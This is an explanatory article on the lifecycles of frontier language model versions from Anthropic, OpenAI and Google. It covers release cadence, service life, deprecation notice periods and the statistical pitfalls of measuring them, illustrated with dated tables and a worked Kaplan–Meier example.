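# How Long Frontier Language Model Versions Stay in Service

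## What does it mean for a model version to be in service?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that make the leading ones. New models appear every few weeks, and old ones often stop working within about a year. A version is one released model with fixed weights and its own name, such as Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. It is in service for as long as people can send it requests and get answers.

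Most people use a version through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude, where they pick it from a menu or use the company's default. Other programs use it through the developer's API, which accepts their requests and returns the model's replies. Businesses can also go through a cloud company. Amazon sells access to many developers' models on its Bedrock platform, and Google and Microsoft run similar platforms. In all these cases, the weights stay on the servers of the company running the model. Once every company running a version has switched it off, nobody outside those companies can use it unless the developer has published the weights for download.

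How long a model version stays in service matters to anyone who wants to know whether it does harm. Developers test models before release, but the tests are small compared with real use. If a fault turns up in one conversation in a million, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. Makers and regulators of drugs and medical devices have the same problem, and part of their answer is post-market surveillance, which means watching a product for harms after it goes on sale. They look for a safety signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to need investigation. To judge a signal, they also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use over which harms could have occurred. Exposure is counted in patients or patient-years for a drug, and in users or conversations for a model. Ten complaints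 in a thousand conversations are much more worrying than ten in a billion. Gathering this evidence takes many years for some drugs and devices, and a model version may be retired before there is enough of it. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in *Model deprecations*, the web page where it lists its shutdowns, saying that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

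### Names that stay put and names that move

A program that calls an API has to name the model it wants, and the type of name determines how much the model behind it can change. A snapshot is a version with a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and is meant not to change. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5*, customers use snapshots to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is an undated name that the model's developer can point at a different version. One of OpenAI's aliases, chat-latest, points to whichever model ChatGPT currently offers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a program that requested chat-latest from July to the end of November used four successive models. Google has similar aliases, such as gemini-flash-latest, and promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind one.

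A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic put dates in its model names until early 2026. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats this difference as a common source of confusion.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because it runs alongside other software: a router that directs requests, safety classifiers that screen them, and sampling logic that picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally produce small differences in what users see. A larger change came on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. OpenAI advised customers who work with images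 to rerun their evaluations, but it kept both models' names. In May it had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the name. This makes reports of harm harder to interpret, because complaints filed under one name may concern two products that behave differently.

### The life of Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 is a useful example because dates are available for nearly every stage of its life. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), states that it became available that day to paying users of the Claude app, the company's programming tool Claude Code, the API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. The release date therefore counts as the start of general availability, the stage at which a version is open to all paying customers and supported for production use. In the same announcement,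 Anthropic promised "substantially larger improvements" to its models within weeks.

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Release in the app, on the API and on two clouds | 0 |
| 16 January 2026 | Removal from the Claude app and Claude Code | 164 |
| 5 June 2026 | Deprecation on Anthropic's API | 304 |
| 8 July 2026 | "Legacy" status on Amazon Bedrock | 337 |
| 5 August 2026 | Retirement on Anthropic's API | 365 |
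| 8 January 2027 | Scheduled end of life on Amazon Bedrock | 521 |

Deprecation is a developer's announcement that it will withdraw a version. The version keeps working until its retirement, or shutdown, when it stops answering requests on a given platform. The notice period is the time between deprecation and retirement, and service life runs from general availability to retirement on the developer's own API. Opus 4.1 had a notice period of 61 days and a service life of 365 days. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave 5 August 2026 as the earliest possible retirement date for Opus 4.1, and Anthropic retired it that day.

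A request to a retired Claude model now returns an error, and the customer has to update their software to request another version. Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 4.1. A platform can instead answer such requests with a different version, which we call automatic routing. The software keeps working, but the customer may not notice that the model has changed.

The 365 days are only one of several possible answers to how long Opus 4.1 lasted. Users of the Claude app lost it after 164 days, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, when the API still had more than six months to run. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sets its own schedule, still offers the model on Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and *Claude Opus 4.1* both give 8 January 2027 as the end date there, though new customers cannot start using a legacy model and existing ones may lose access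 after 15 days without activity. Google Cloud's *Claude Opus 4.1* says only that the model will not be retired on Google's platform before 5 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* confirms that versions with the same snapshot date are identical across platforms. A study of the model's weights could therefore continue on Bedrock after the API had closed, but a study of how people used it in the Claude app could not.

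Companies label the stages of a version's withdrawal inconsistently, so comparing companies requires first matching each label to the event it describes. In January, Anthropic announced the version's removal from its app under the heading "deprecated", although the version had already gone from the menu. AWS uses "legacy" for a version with an end date, whereas Anthropic uses it for a version that gets no more updates and might be deprecated later. OpenAI uses "shutdown" for what Anthropic calls "retirement".

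Service can also stop and start again. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. A service life counted from the first day to the last includes those 19 days, when ordinary users could not use the version.

### Usage life

A version can be in service with hardly anyone using it. Its usage life, the time during which it carries a substantial share of traffic, may be much shorter than its service life. For example, everyone who chose models from the Claude app's menu had to stop using Opus 4.1 there long before API access to it ended.

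An analyst can quantify "substantial" in two simple ways. One is to plot a version's share of traffic for each week since its release, which shows how fast users arrive and leave. The other is to find the week when the share was highest and count the time until it fell to half that level. If a version peaks at 30% of traffic in its fifth week and drops to 15% in its fourteenth, the time from peak to half is nine weeks, even if the version stays available through the API for another eight months.

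Both measures depend on whose traffic is counted. Developers know their own figures but seldom publish them by version. Much of the public evidence comes from aggregators, platforms such as OpenRouter that give access to many developers' models through one interface and can count usage across them. Aggregators' customers are not representative of all AI users. When total traffic is growing, a falling share is also a poor guide to how many chances a version has to do harm. If its share halves while total traffic doubles, it still handles the same number of requests.

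### Three ways to get the numbers wrong

"Release date" can refer to an announcement, the start of limited access or general availability. According to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google announced the model on 28 October 2026, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and at first offered it only to selected cyber defenders. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also describes a limited release to cybersecurity companies. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 10 November, the date of Google's own post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). This 13-day difference is small compared with a service life of a year, but dating Argon by its announcement and Carbon by its general availability would nearly double the gap between the two releases, from two weeks to almost four.

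Some versions never reach the general public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A company may also call a version "generally available" when it does not meet the definition given above, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model offered through a programme for approved organisations. In apps, access often depends on what the customer pays. When GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, OpenAI left out users of its Free and Go plans. General availability on the API is the most comparable starting point across companies, although some people may have used the version earlier and many app users may get it later or never.

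The end date causes a different problem, which statisticians call censoring. If a version is still in service, we know only that its lifetime will exceed its present age. This is normal in the field. Of the 25 versions in Anthropic's table of current and recently retired models, 18 had yet to retire on 6 December 2026. An average over the other seven leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, which Anthropic released on 15 October 2025 and which had already lasted 417 days, longer than Opus 4.1 did. The problem is greatest for recent releases, because any that have already retired must have had short lifetimes.

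Take five imaginary versions. Two retired, after 200 and 365 days, and three still work, at ages of 250, 400 and 400 days. The finished lives average 282.5 days, which is misleading, because two of the five have already passed 400. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes use of all five. At each retirement the analyst takes the versions that had lasted until that age, works out the fraction that survived it, and multiplies the fractions together. Four of five survived day 200. Only three had been in service for 365 days, and two of those survived that day. The estimated chance of lasting more than 365 days is then

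$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.53.$$

A typical version in this made-up group probably lasts more than a year, although the retired versions lasted well under a year on average. The method assumes that newer versions will be retired at the same rate as older ones were at the same age. If developers have begun to retire models sooner, the estimate will be too high.

Finally, a count can mix products that were never meant to last equally long. A preview is a version that a developer offers before general availability, usually with weaker promises about how long it will stay available. In a list of models that predates Gemini 4, Google marked the preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as shut down while offering a stable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Counting that preview as a short-lived model would be a mistake, because the model had moved to a stable release. But leaving out all previews would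 exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model that Google offered only as a preview in the same list, so previews should be recorded in a separate column.

Specialised variants, such as models for programming, speech or images, also need to be counted separately. OpenAI sets different minimum notice periods for generally available models, specialised variants and previews. Of the 34 entries on its list of upcoming shutdowns, 20 are for image, speech or other audio models. A tally of the whole list would therefore reflect the turnover of transcription and image tools more than how long a main version like GPT-5 stays in service.

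## How often do the leading developers release new versions?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has released a new main version about every 53 days. Anthropic has updated Claude Opus, one of its larger models, about every 60 days, and in the summer of 2026 Google released successors to its Gemini Flash model as little as 20 days apart. These intervals depend on what counts as a new version, and under some reasonable counting rules they are less than half as long.

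### A dated list

The table below lists each company's main versions, meaning the general-purpose text models it offered as its leading or standard choice. It leaves out small models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, variants for coding, speech or images, and models open only to approved customers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a study of 23 model versions, follows a similar rule but also leaves out OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table includes o1 and o3 because each was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out.

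Dates are for general availability on the developer's API. A preview appears only if that version never got any further.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | Claude 1 (14 Mar), 1.3 (18 Apr), 2 (11 Jul), 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May), o1 (17 Dec) | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet (4 Mar), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), revised 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | 1.5 Pro and Flash (23 May), revised 1.5 Pro and Flash (24 Sep) |
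| 2025 | GPT-4.5 preview (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro preview (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro and Flash (17 Jun), 3 Pro preview (18 Nov), 3 Flash preview (17 Dec) |
| 2026 | 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (24 Apr), 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 (3 Sep), 6.1 (29 Sep), 6.2 (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 3.1 Pro preview (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) |

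Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's own changelog, and the Google dates up to Argon come from the Gemini API changelog (Google, 2026). The dates for the later Gemini 4 models come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notices. The Anthropic dates come mainly from the public tracker endoflife.date, and two checks support them. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for its main 2026 versions fall exactly a year after the tracker's release dates, and the research group Epoch AI has the same release dates for the ones it lists.

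The tracker is less reliable for variants. Its OpenAI page at endoflife.date lists GPT-5 Pro as released on 7 August 2025 and o3-pro on 16 April 2025, when their base models came out. OpenAI released the variants on 6 October and 10 June. The tracker also dates Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21 June 2024, one day after the date in the model's name, but dates in names are not always release dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, though its name contains the date 1 November.

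### OpenAI's eight intervals

| Version | Release on the API | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 49 |

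In order of length, the intervals are 26, 28, 49, 50, 56, 76, 84 and 98 days. The median is 53 days, halfway between the fourth and fifth intervals, and the average is 58. Small disagreements over dates make little difference. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) has one notice of GPT-6.2 dated 17 November and another dated 18 November, and the median is 53 days with either date.

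GPT-5.3 is missing because OpenAI never released a plain GPT-5.3 on the API. It released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 24 February 2026, and an alias for the GPT-5.3 Instant model then in ChatGPT on 3 March. Adding either one lowers the median interval to 50 days, and adding both lowers it to 49.5. Adding the alias has a much larger effect on the shortest interval, which falls to two days because GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March.

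Leaving out GPT-6.1 makes a bigger difference, raising the median from 53 days to 75. OpenAI sells the GPT-6 generation in tiers, with Astra as the most capable and Sol as a cheaper model. GPT-6.1 came out only as Sol and, four weeks later, as the still cheaper Terra. Someone who always used OpenAI's best model therefore had nothing to switch to for the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol customers, by contrast, got GPT-6.1 Sol a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September.

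OpenAI releases a new main version every seven to eleven weeks. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) puts the median age of the models in published comparative studies at 474 days, long enough for OpenAI to release eight or nine main versions.

### Anthropic, Google and a Chinese contrast

Anthropic's Opus line is more regular. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the intervals between releases are 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, with a median of 60. The Fable line, which began in June 2026, has had two intervals, of 84 and 69 days. Because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days, ordinary customers could use it for 65 days before Fable 5.1 was released.

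Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line, gets new versions about half as often. Its last three intervals are 141, 133 and 90 days. Across all three lines, the median gap between releases from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 is 24 days. A business that uses only Sonnet gets a new version every three to five months, while a safety researcher who tests every Anthropic model has a new one to test every three or four weeks.

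Google's releases come in bursts. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the newest Flash model for 63 days, 3.6 Flash for 23 and 3.7 Flash for 20. Flash began as Google's cheaper line, but it belongs among the main versions because Google had little else new for most of 2026. Google previewed Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and released no other general-purpose model larger than Flash until Gemini 4 Argon, 236 days later. By then Flash had overtaken Pro in Epoch AI's scores, which place 3.7 Flash above 3.1 Pro.

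Four Gemini 4 models followed within 36 days, at intervals of 28, 2 and 6 days. Only the first interval is between a model and its successor, since Google has named Carbon as the replacement for Argon, at the same standard price. Hydrogen and Neon are cheaper tiers, priced at $1.50 and $3 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends, compared with $4 for Carbon. According to Releasebot, Google's upgrade advice for Hydrogen is written for users of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the interval for those customers was 71 days.

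Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, is slower. By Epoch AI's dates, it released its general models Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 between July 2025 and July 2026, at a median interval of 85 days. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) dates the K3 launch to 17 July, a day later than Epoch AI does. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. Both figures can be right if only K2, K2.5 and K3 count as major, since they came 199 and 170 days apart. Moonshot expects the six-month interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which suggests that access to chips limits how often it can release.

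### How much faster than in 2023 and 2024?

By the table's rule, OpenAI had four main versions in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1), with gaps of 392, 34 and 218 days between them. Three gaps are too few for a useful median, but they average 215 days, compared with 58 since GPT-5. On this count, OpenAI now releases main versions 3.7 times as often.

Much of that increase disappears if the count includes changes that OpenAI made without a new version number. It updated GPT-4 in June 2023, offered GPT-4 Turbo as a preview that November and revised the preview in January 2024. It also put out o1-preview in September 2024 and new snapshots of GPT-4o in August and November. Customers had to cope with each of these much as they now cope with a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Counting all of them gives nine intervals for 2023 and 2024, averaging 72 days. OpenAI's changelog has no such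 dated updates for the main GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, so the recent average stays at 58 days, and the speed-up shrinks from 3.7 times to 1.2. (Neither figure includes updates to aliases such as chat-latest.)

Anthropic releases new versions more often than it used to because it now regularly updates more product lines. It released a main version every 98 days on average from Claude 1 to the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 32 days from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2. The Sonnet line has barely changed pace. Its two intervals in 2024 were 108 and 124 days, and its three most recent average 121. But Anthropic now updates Opus frequently too, after leaving 444 days between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, and it has added Fable.

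Google's Flash line sped up only recently. Its first three release intervals, from May 2024 to June 2025, were between 124 and 134 days. Then 336 days passed between the general releases of 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, with a preview of 3 Flash about halfway through. The next intervals were 23 and 20 days, but both fell in a single summer, so it is too early to call them Google's normal pace.

### Do version numbers mark comparable changes?

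The intervals between releases could shrink without models changing any faster if companies were giving new version numbers to ever smaller changes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can help check whether this is happening. It combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The data run to August 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

| Step | Days between releases | Change in score |
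|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | +23.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 | 444 | +16.5 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 57 | +3.9 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | +5.0 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 70 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | 63 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its revision | 124 | +4.3 |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the smallest changes may not be real. Even so, version numbers don't measure change consistently. The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 raised the score less than the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and less than a quarter as much as the previous whole-number step. The October 2024 revision of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got no new number, raised the score more than any single step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

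A high score also isn't a direct measure of safety. Google made 3.6 Flash less wordy and cheaper than 3.5 Flash, while its score stayed level. Such a change in style could alter how a model responds to a distressed user, so for someone looking for harms, a version with the same score as its predecessor is still a different product.

Epoch AI found large gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks of the time. But many people were disappointed by GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes their disappointment to more frequent releases. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users had already tried o1 and o3, so they compared it with o3, which scored only three points lower, rather than with GPT-4.

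### Why the pace has quickened

AI is improving faster than it was, which explains a good part of the change. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because a company that ships an improvement in three instalments sets its first record sooner than one that ships it all at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adjusted for this by drawing a straight line between each record and the next, so that extra releases along the way did not make progress look faster. Three of the four measures still showed an acceleration. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, did not. The three that did focus heavily on mathematics and programming,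 so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

By a rough calculation, the old average gap of 215 days between OpenAI's main versions brought a gain of about 3.5 points, at the old rate of progress of 6 points a year. The current gap of 58 days brings about 2.2 points, at 14 points a year. If the steps had stayed the same size, faster progress alone would have made releases 2.3 times as frequent. They became 3.7 times as frequent because the steps also became smaller. But if the old count includes every dated update, the average gap was 72 days and the gain only 1.2 points, so today's numbered versions are larger steps than the updates of 2023 and 2024. These estimates are rough because they use trends for the whole industry and leave out the one-off jump when reasoning models arrived.

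Having more tiers adds release dates but doesn't make any one product change faster. OpenAI released all three tiers of GPT-5.6 on the same day. It spread out the next generation, releasing Astra on 3 September, Sol and Luna on 22 September, and Terra, as GPT-6.1, on 26 October. Since July 2026, the median gap between days on which OpenAI released any general text model has been 22 days.

Published counts differ for the same reason. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only major models and found 13 from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between early 2023 and June 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) included the variants and counted 63 models from OpenAI and 223 across ten developers. Its headline figure is the gap between releases anywhere in the industry, which is a poor guide to how long any one model stays current.

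For the year to June 2026, SwiftAlerts' figures for OpenAI and Google, five and four releases, match the table above. It counts six releases for Anthropic, compared with eight in the table, apparently because it leaves out some of the parallel lines. It also counts none for Meta, although Epoch AI's list includes Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026. SwiftAlerts was testing the academic Ethan Mollick's idea that companies whose AI helps to build its own successors should release faster and faster. It found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates were rising, as Mollick had suggested, but acknowledged that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same rise.

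Competition affects the timing of some releases. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2 as a "code red" response to Gemini. OpenAI released it 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview and 28 days after GPT-5.1, the second-shortest of OpenAI's eight intervals between versions. Rivals' releases also bunch together. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Between 9 and 18 November that year, all three companies released new main versions on a total of five days.

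## How much notice do developers promise, and how much do they give?

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and now gives almost exactly that. OpenAI promises six months for its main models and usually gives that much, but it gave only three months for the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. Google has published a minimum notice period only for preview models, and in October 2026 it withdrew two stable Gemini models the same day it announced their deprecation.

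### The written promises

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It posts each retirement on its deprecations page and emails customers who are using the model through its own API, but customers of cloud platforms have to look up the date themselves. The promise doesn't cover invitation-only models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic deprecated on 9 June 2026 without setting a retirement date. It also doesn't cover temporary suspensions, such as that of Claude Fable 5 in June.

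OpenAI has three minimums:

- at least 6 months for generally available models;
- at least 3 months for image generators and for specialised variants of generally available models, such as those for coding or deep research;
- "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks" for previews.

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner if safety or compliance concerns require it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI has since removed that sentence. The three-month group also did not include image generators at that time. In June, OpenAI gave customers 182 days' notice for gpt-image-1.5. In November, it gave 92 days' notice for gpt-image-2, the model it had told those customers to move to.

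In early 2026, Google's *Gemini models* promised Gemini API customers at least two weeks' notice for preview models but gave no figure for stable ones. Google also promised to email customers two weeks before an alias changes, but since 20 July 2026 that promise has covered only changes that could break customers' software, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which logs edits to Google's documentation.

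### Anthropic: from six months to two

The tables below count notice from the public announcement, though some customers hear earlier. In *Has `gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview` been deprecated?*, Benjamin_Hughes described an email from Google on 14 October 2025 about a shutdown on 9 December. He couldn't find the shutdown on Google's public pages.

| Announced | Anthropic versions | Retirement | Days |
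|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Sep 2024 | Claude 1 and Claude Instant | 6 Nov 2024 | 63 |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Claude 2, 2.1 and 3 Sonnet | 21 Jul 2025 | 181 |
| 30 Jun 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 |
| 13 Aug 2025 | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Claude 3 Haiku | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 |
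| 14 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 |
| 5 Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 |

Anthropic has always given at least the 60 days' notice it promises. Claude 3 Opus got three times as much notice as Opus 4.5, and no version has had more than 62 days since December 2025. The six-month notices of 2025 look like exceptions, because Anthropic's first retirement, in 2024, also came with about two months' notice. A customer planning ahead should assume 60 days and not count on more.

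### OpenAI: usually three months or six

| Announced | OpenAI versions | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mar 2023 | Codex programming models | 23 Mar 2023 | 3 |
| 6 Jul 2023 | GPT-3 and early GPT-3.5 models | 4 Jan 2024 | 182 |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 snapshot | 13 Sep 2024 | 312 |
| 6 Jun 2024 | gpt-4-32k, a GPT-4 for long documents | 6 Jun 2025 | 365 |
| 14 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.5 preview | 14 Jul 2025 | 91 |
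| 28 Apr 2025 | o1-preview | 28 Jul 2025 | 91 |
| 28 Apr 2025 | o1-mini | 27 Oct 2025 | 182 |
| 26 Sep 2025 | GPT-4, first snapshot | 26 Mar 2026 | 181 |
| 22 Apr 2026 | Chat and coding variants of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 23 Jul 2026 | 92 |
| 22 Apr 2026 | GPT-4 Turbo, first GPT-4o snapshot, o1 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 |
| 11 Jun 2026 | GPT-5 and o3 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 |
| 1 Oct 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 |
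| 14 Oct 2026 | Later GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 |

The three-day notice for Codex may overstate how abrupt the end was. One Codex model, code-davinci-002, appears again among the January 2024 shutdowns, so some customers apparently kept access until then. The 365-day notice for gpt-4-32k makes its end look more gradual than it was, because OpenAI closed the model to new users 11 days after the announcement.

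Since April 2025, OpenAI has mostly given about three months' notice for previews and specialised variants and about six for generally available models. Previews have received much more notice than the two weeks in the policy, but three months can still feel short to customers who miss the first announcement. In April 2025, OpenAI announced the end of the GPT-4.5 preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reports that a reminder email in June set off an outcry among developers. By then they had between two and six weeks left.

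### The missing three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

The last row of OpenAI's table shows three months' notice instead of the six months in the policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down five snapshots on 14 January 2027: two of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

None of the five models has "preview" in its name, which is how OpenAI marks previews, and none resembles the chat, coding or research models it gives as examples of specialised variants. OpenAI had also treated close relatives of these models as generally available. In April it gave 184 days' notice for the first GPT-4o snapshot and for GPT-4.1 nano. On 1 October, two weeks before the announcement, it gave 182 days' notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised variant for which three months would have been enough.

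OpenAI's shutdown list gives no reason for the shorter notice, which the policy allows only for safety or compliance. The shorter notice could be a mistake. In April 2026, OpenAI sent an email that wrongly announced the end of a model for searching text. Developers in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, noticed that the email also gave an October shutdown date for a GPT-4 preview that had closed in March. But the list still showed the January date in November, when OpenAI added gpt-image-2 to it.

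Attentive customers had some warning that API changes might come later. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT, it wrote that there were no changes in the API "at this time". That wording gave customers no date for scheduling a migration.

The discrepancy has attracted little attention. A complaint posted on OpenAI's forum on 30 October about a shutdown "without required notice" had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. Another thread, asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement", had eight replies. But the thread about the April shutdowns drew more than 8,000 views, although OpenAI had kept to its stated minimums. One developer there called the list "ridiculous" and "super fast" and talked of switching to Mistral or to Chinese or open models. Others were upset about losing models they had spent a long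 time adapting to their needs. Developers seem to care more about which models they lose than about whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

### Google: sometimes no notice at all

| Announced | Google versions | Stage | Shutdown or rerouting | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stable | 1 Jun 2026 | 103 |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 |
| 10 Mar 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, September 2025 | Preview | 31 Mar 2026 | 21 |
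| 7 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Preview | 25 May 2026 | 18 |
| 8 Oct 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Stable | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 |
| 2 Nov 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Stable | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Stable | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 |

The 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the two weeks Google had promised for previews, unless Google emailed customers before updating its changelog. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the longest notice in the table, and some users had even more. Google had earlier set the shutdown for 31 March, then moved it to 1 June.

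The zero is the most surprising entry. According to its changelog, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026 and was already sending requests for them to newer models. Customers had little reason to expect this, because when Google released 3.7 Flash in August, it advertised an introductory price that would last until the end of the year. Businesses using Google's cloud platform were better off, since its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both models as supported on 16 November.

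The November and December dates come from Releasebot's copies of Google's notices. A software directory's entry for *Gemini 2.5 Pro* confirms the 1 December date for that model. Releasebot's copy is the only evidence for the Argon change, which is still nine days away.

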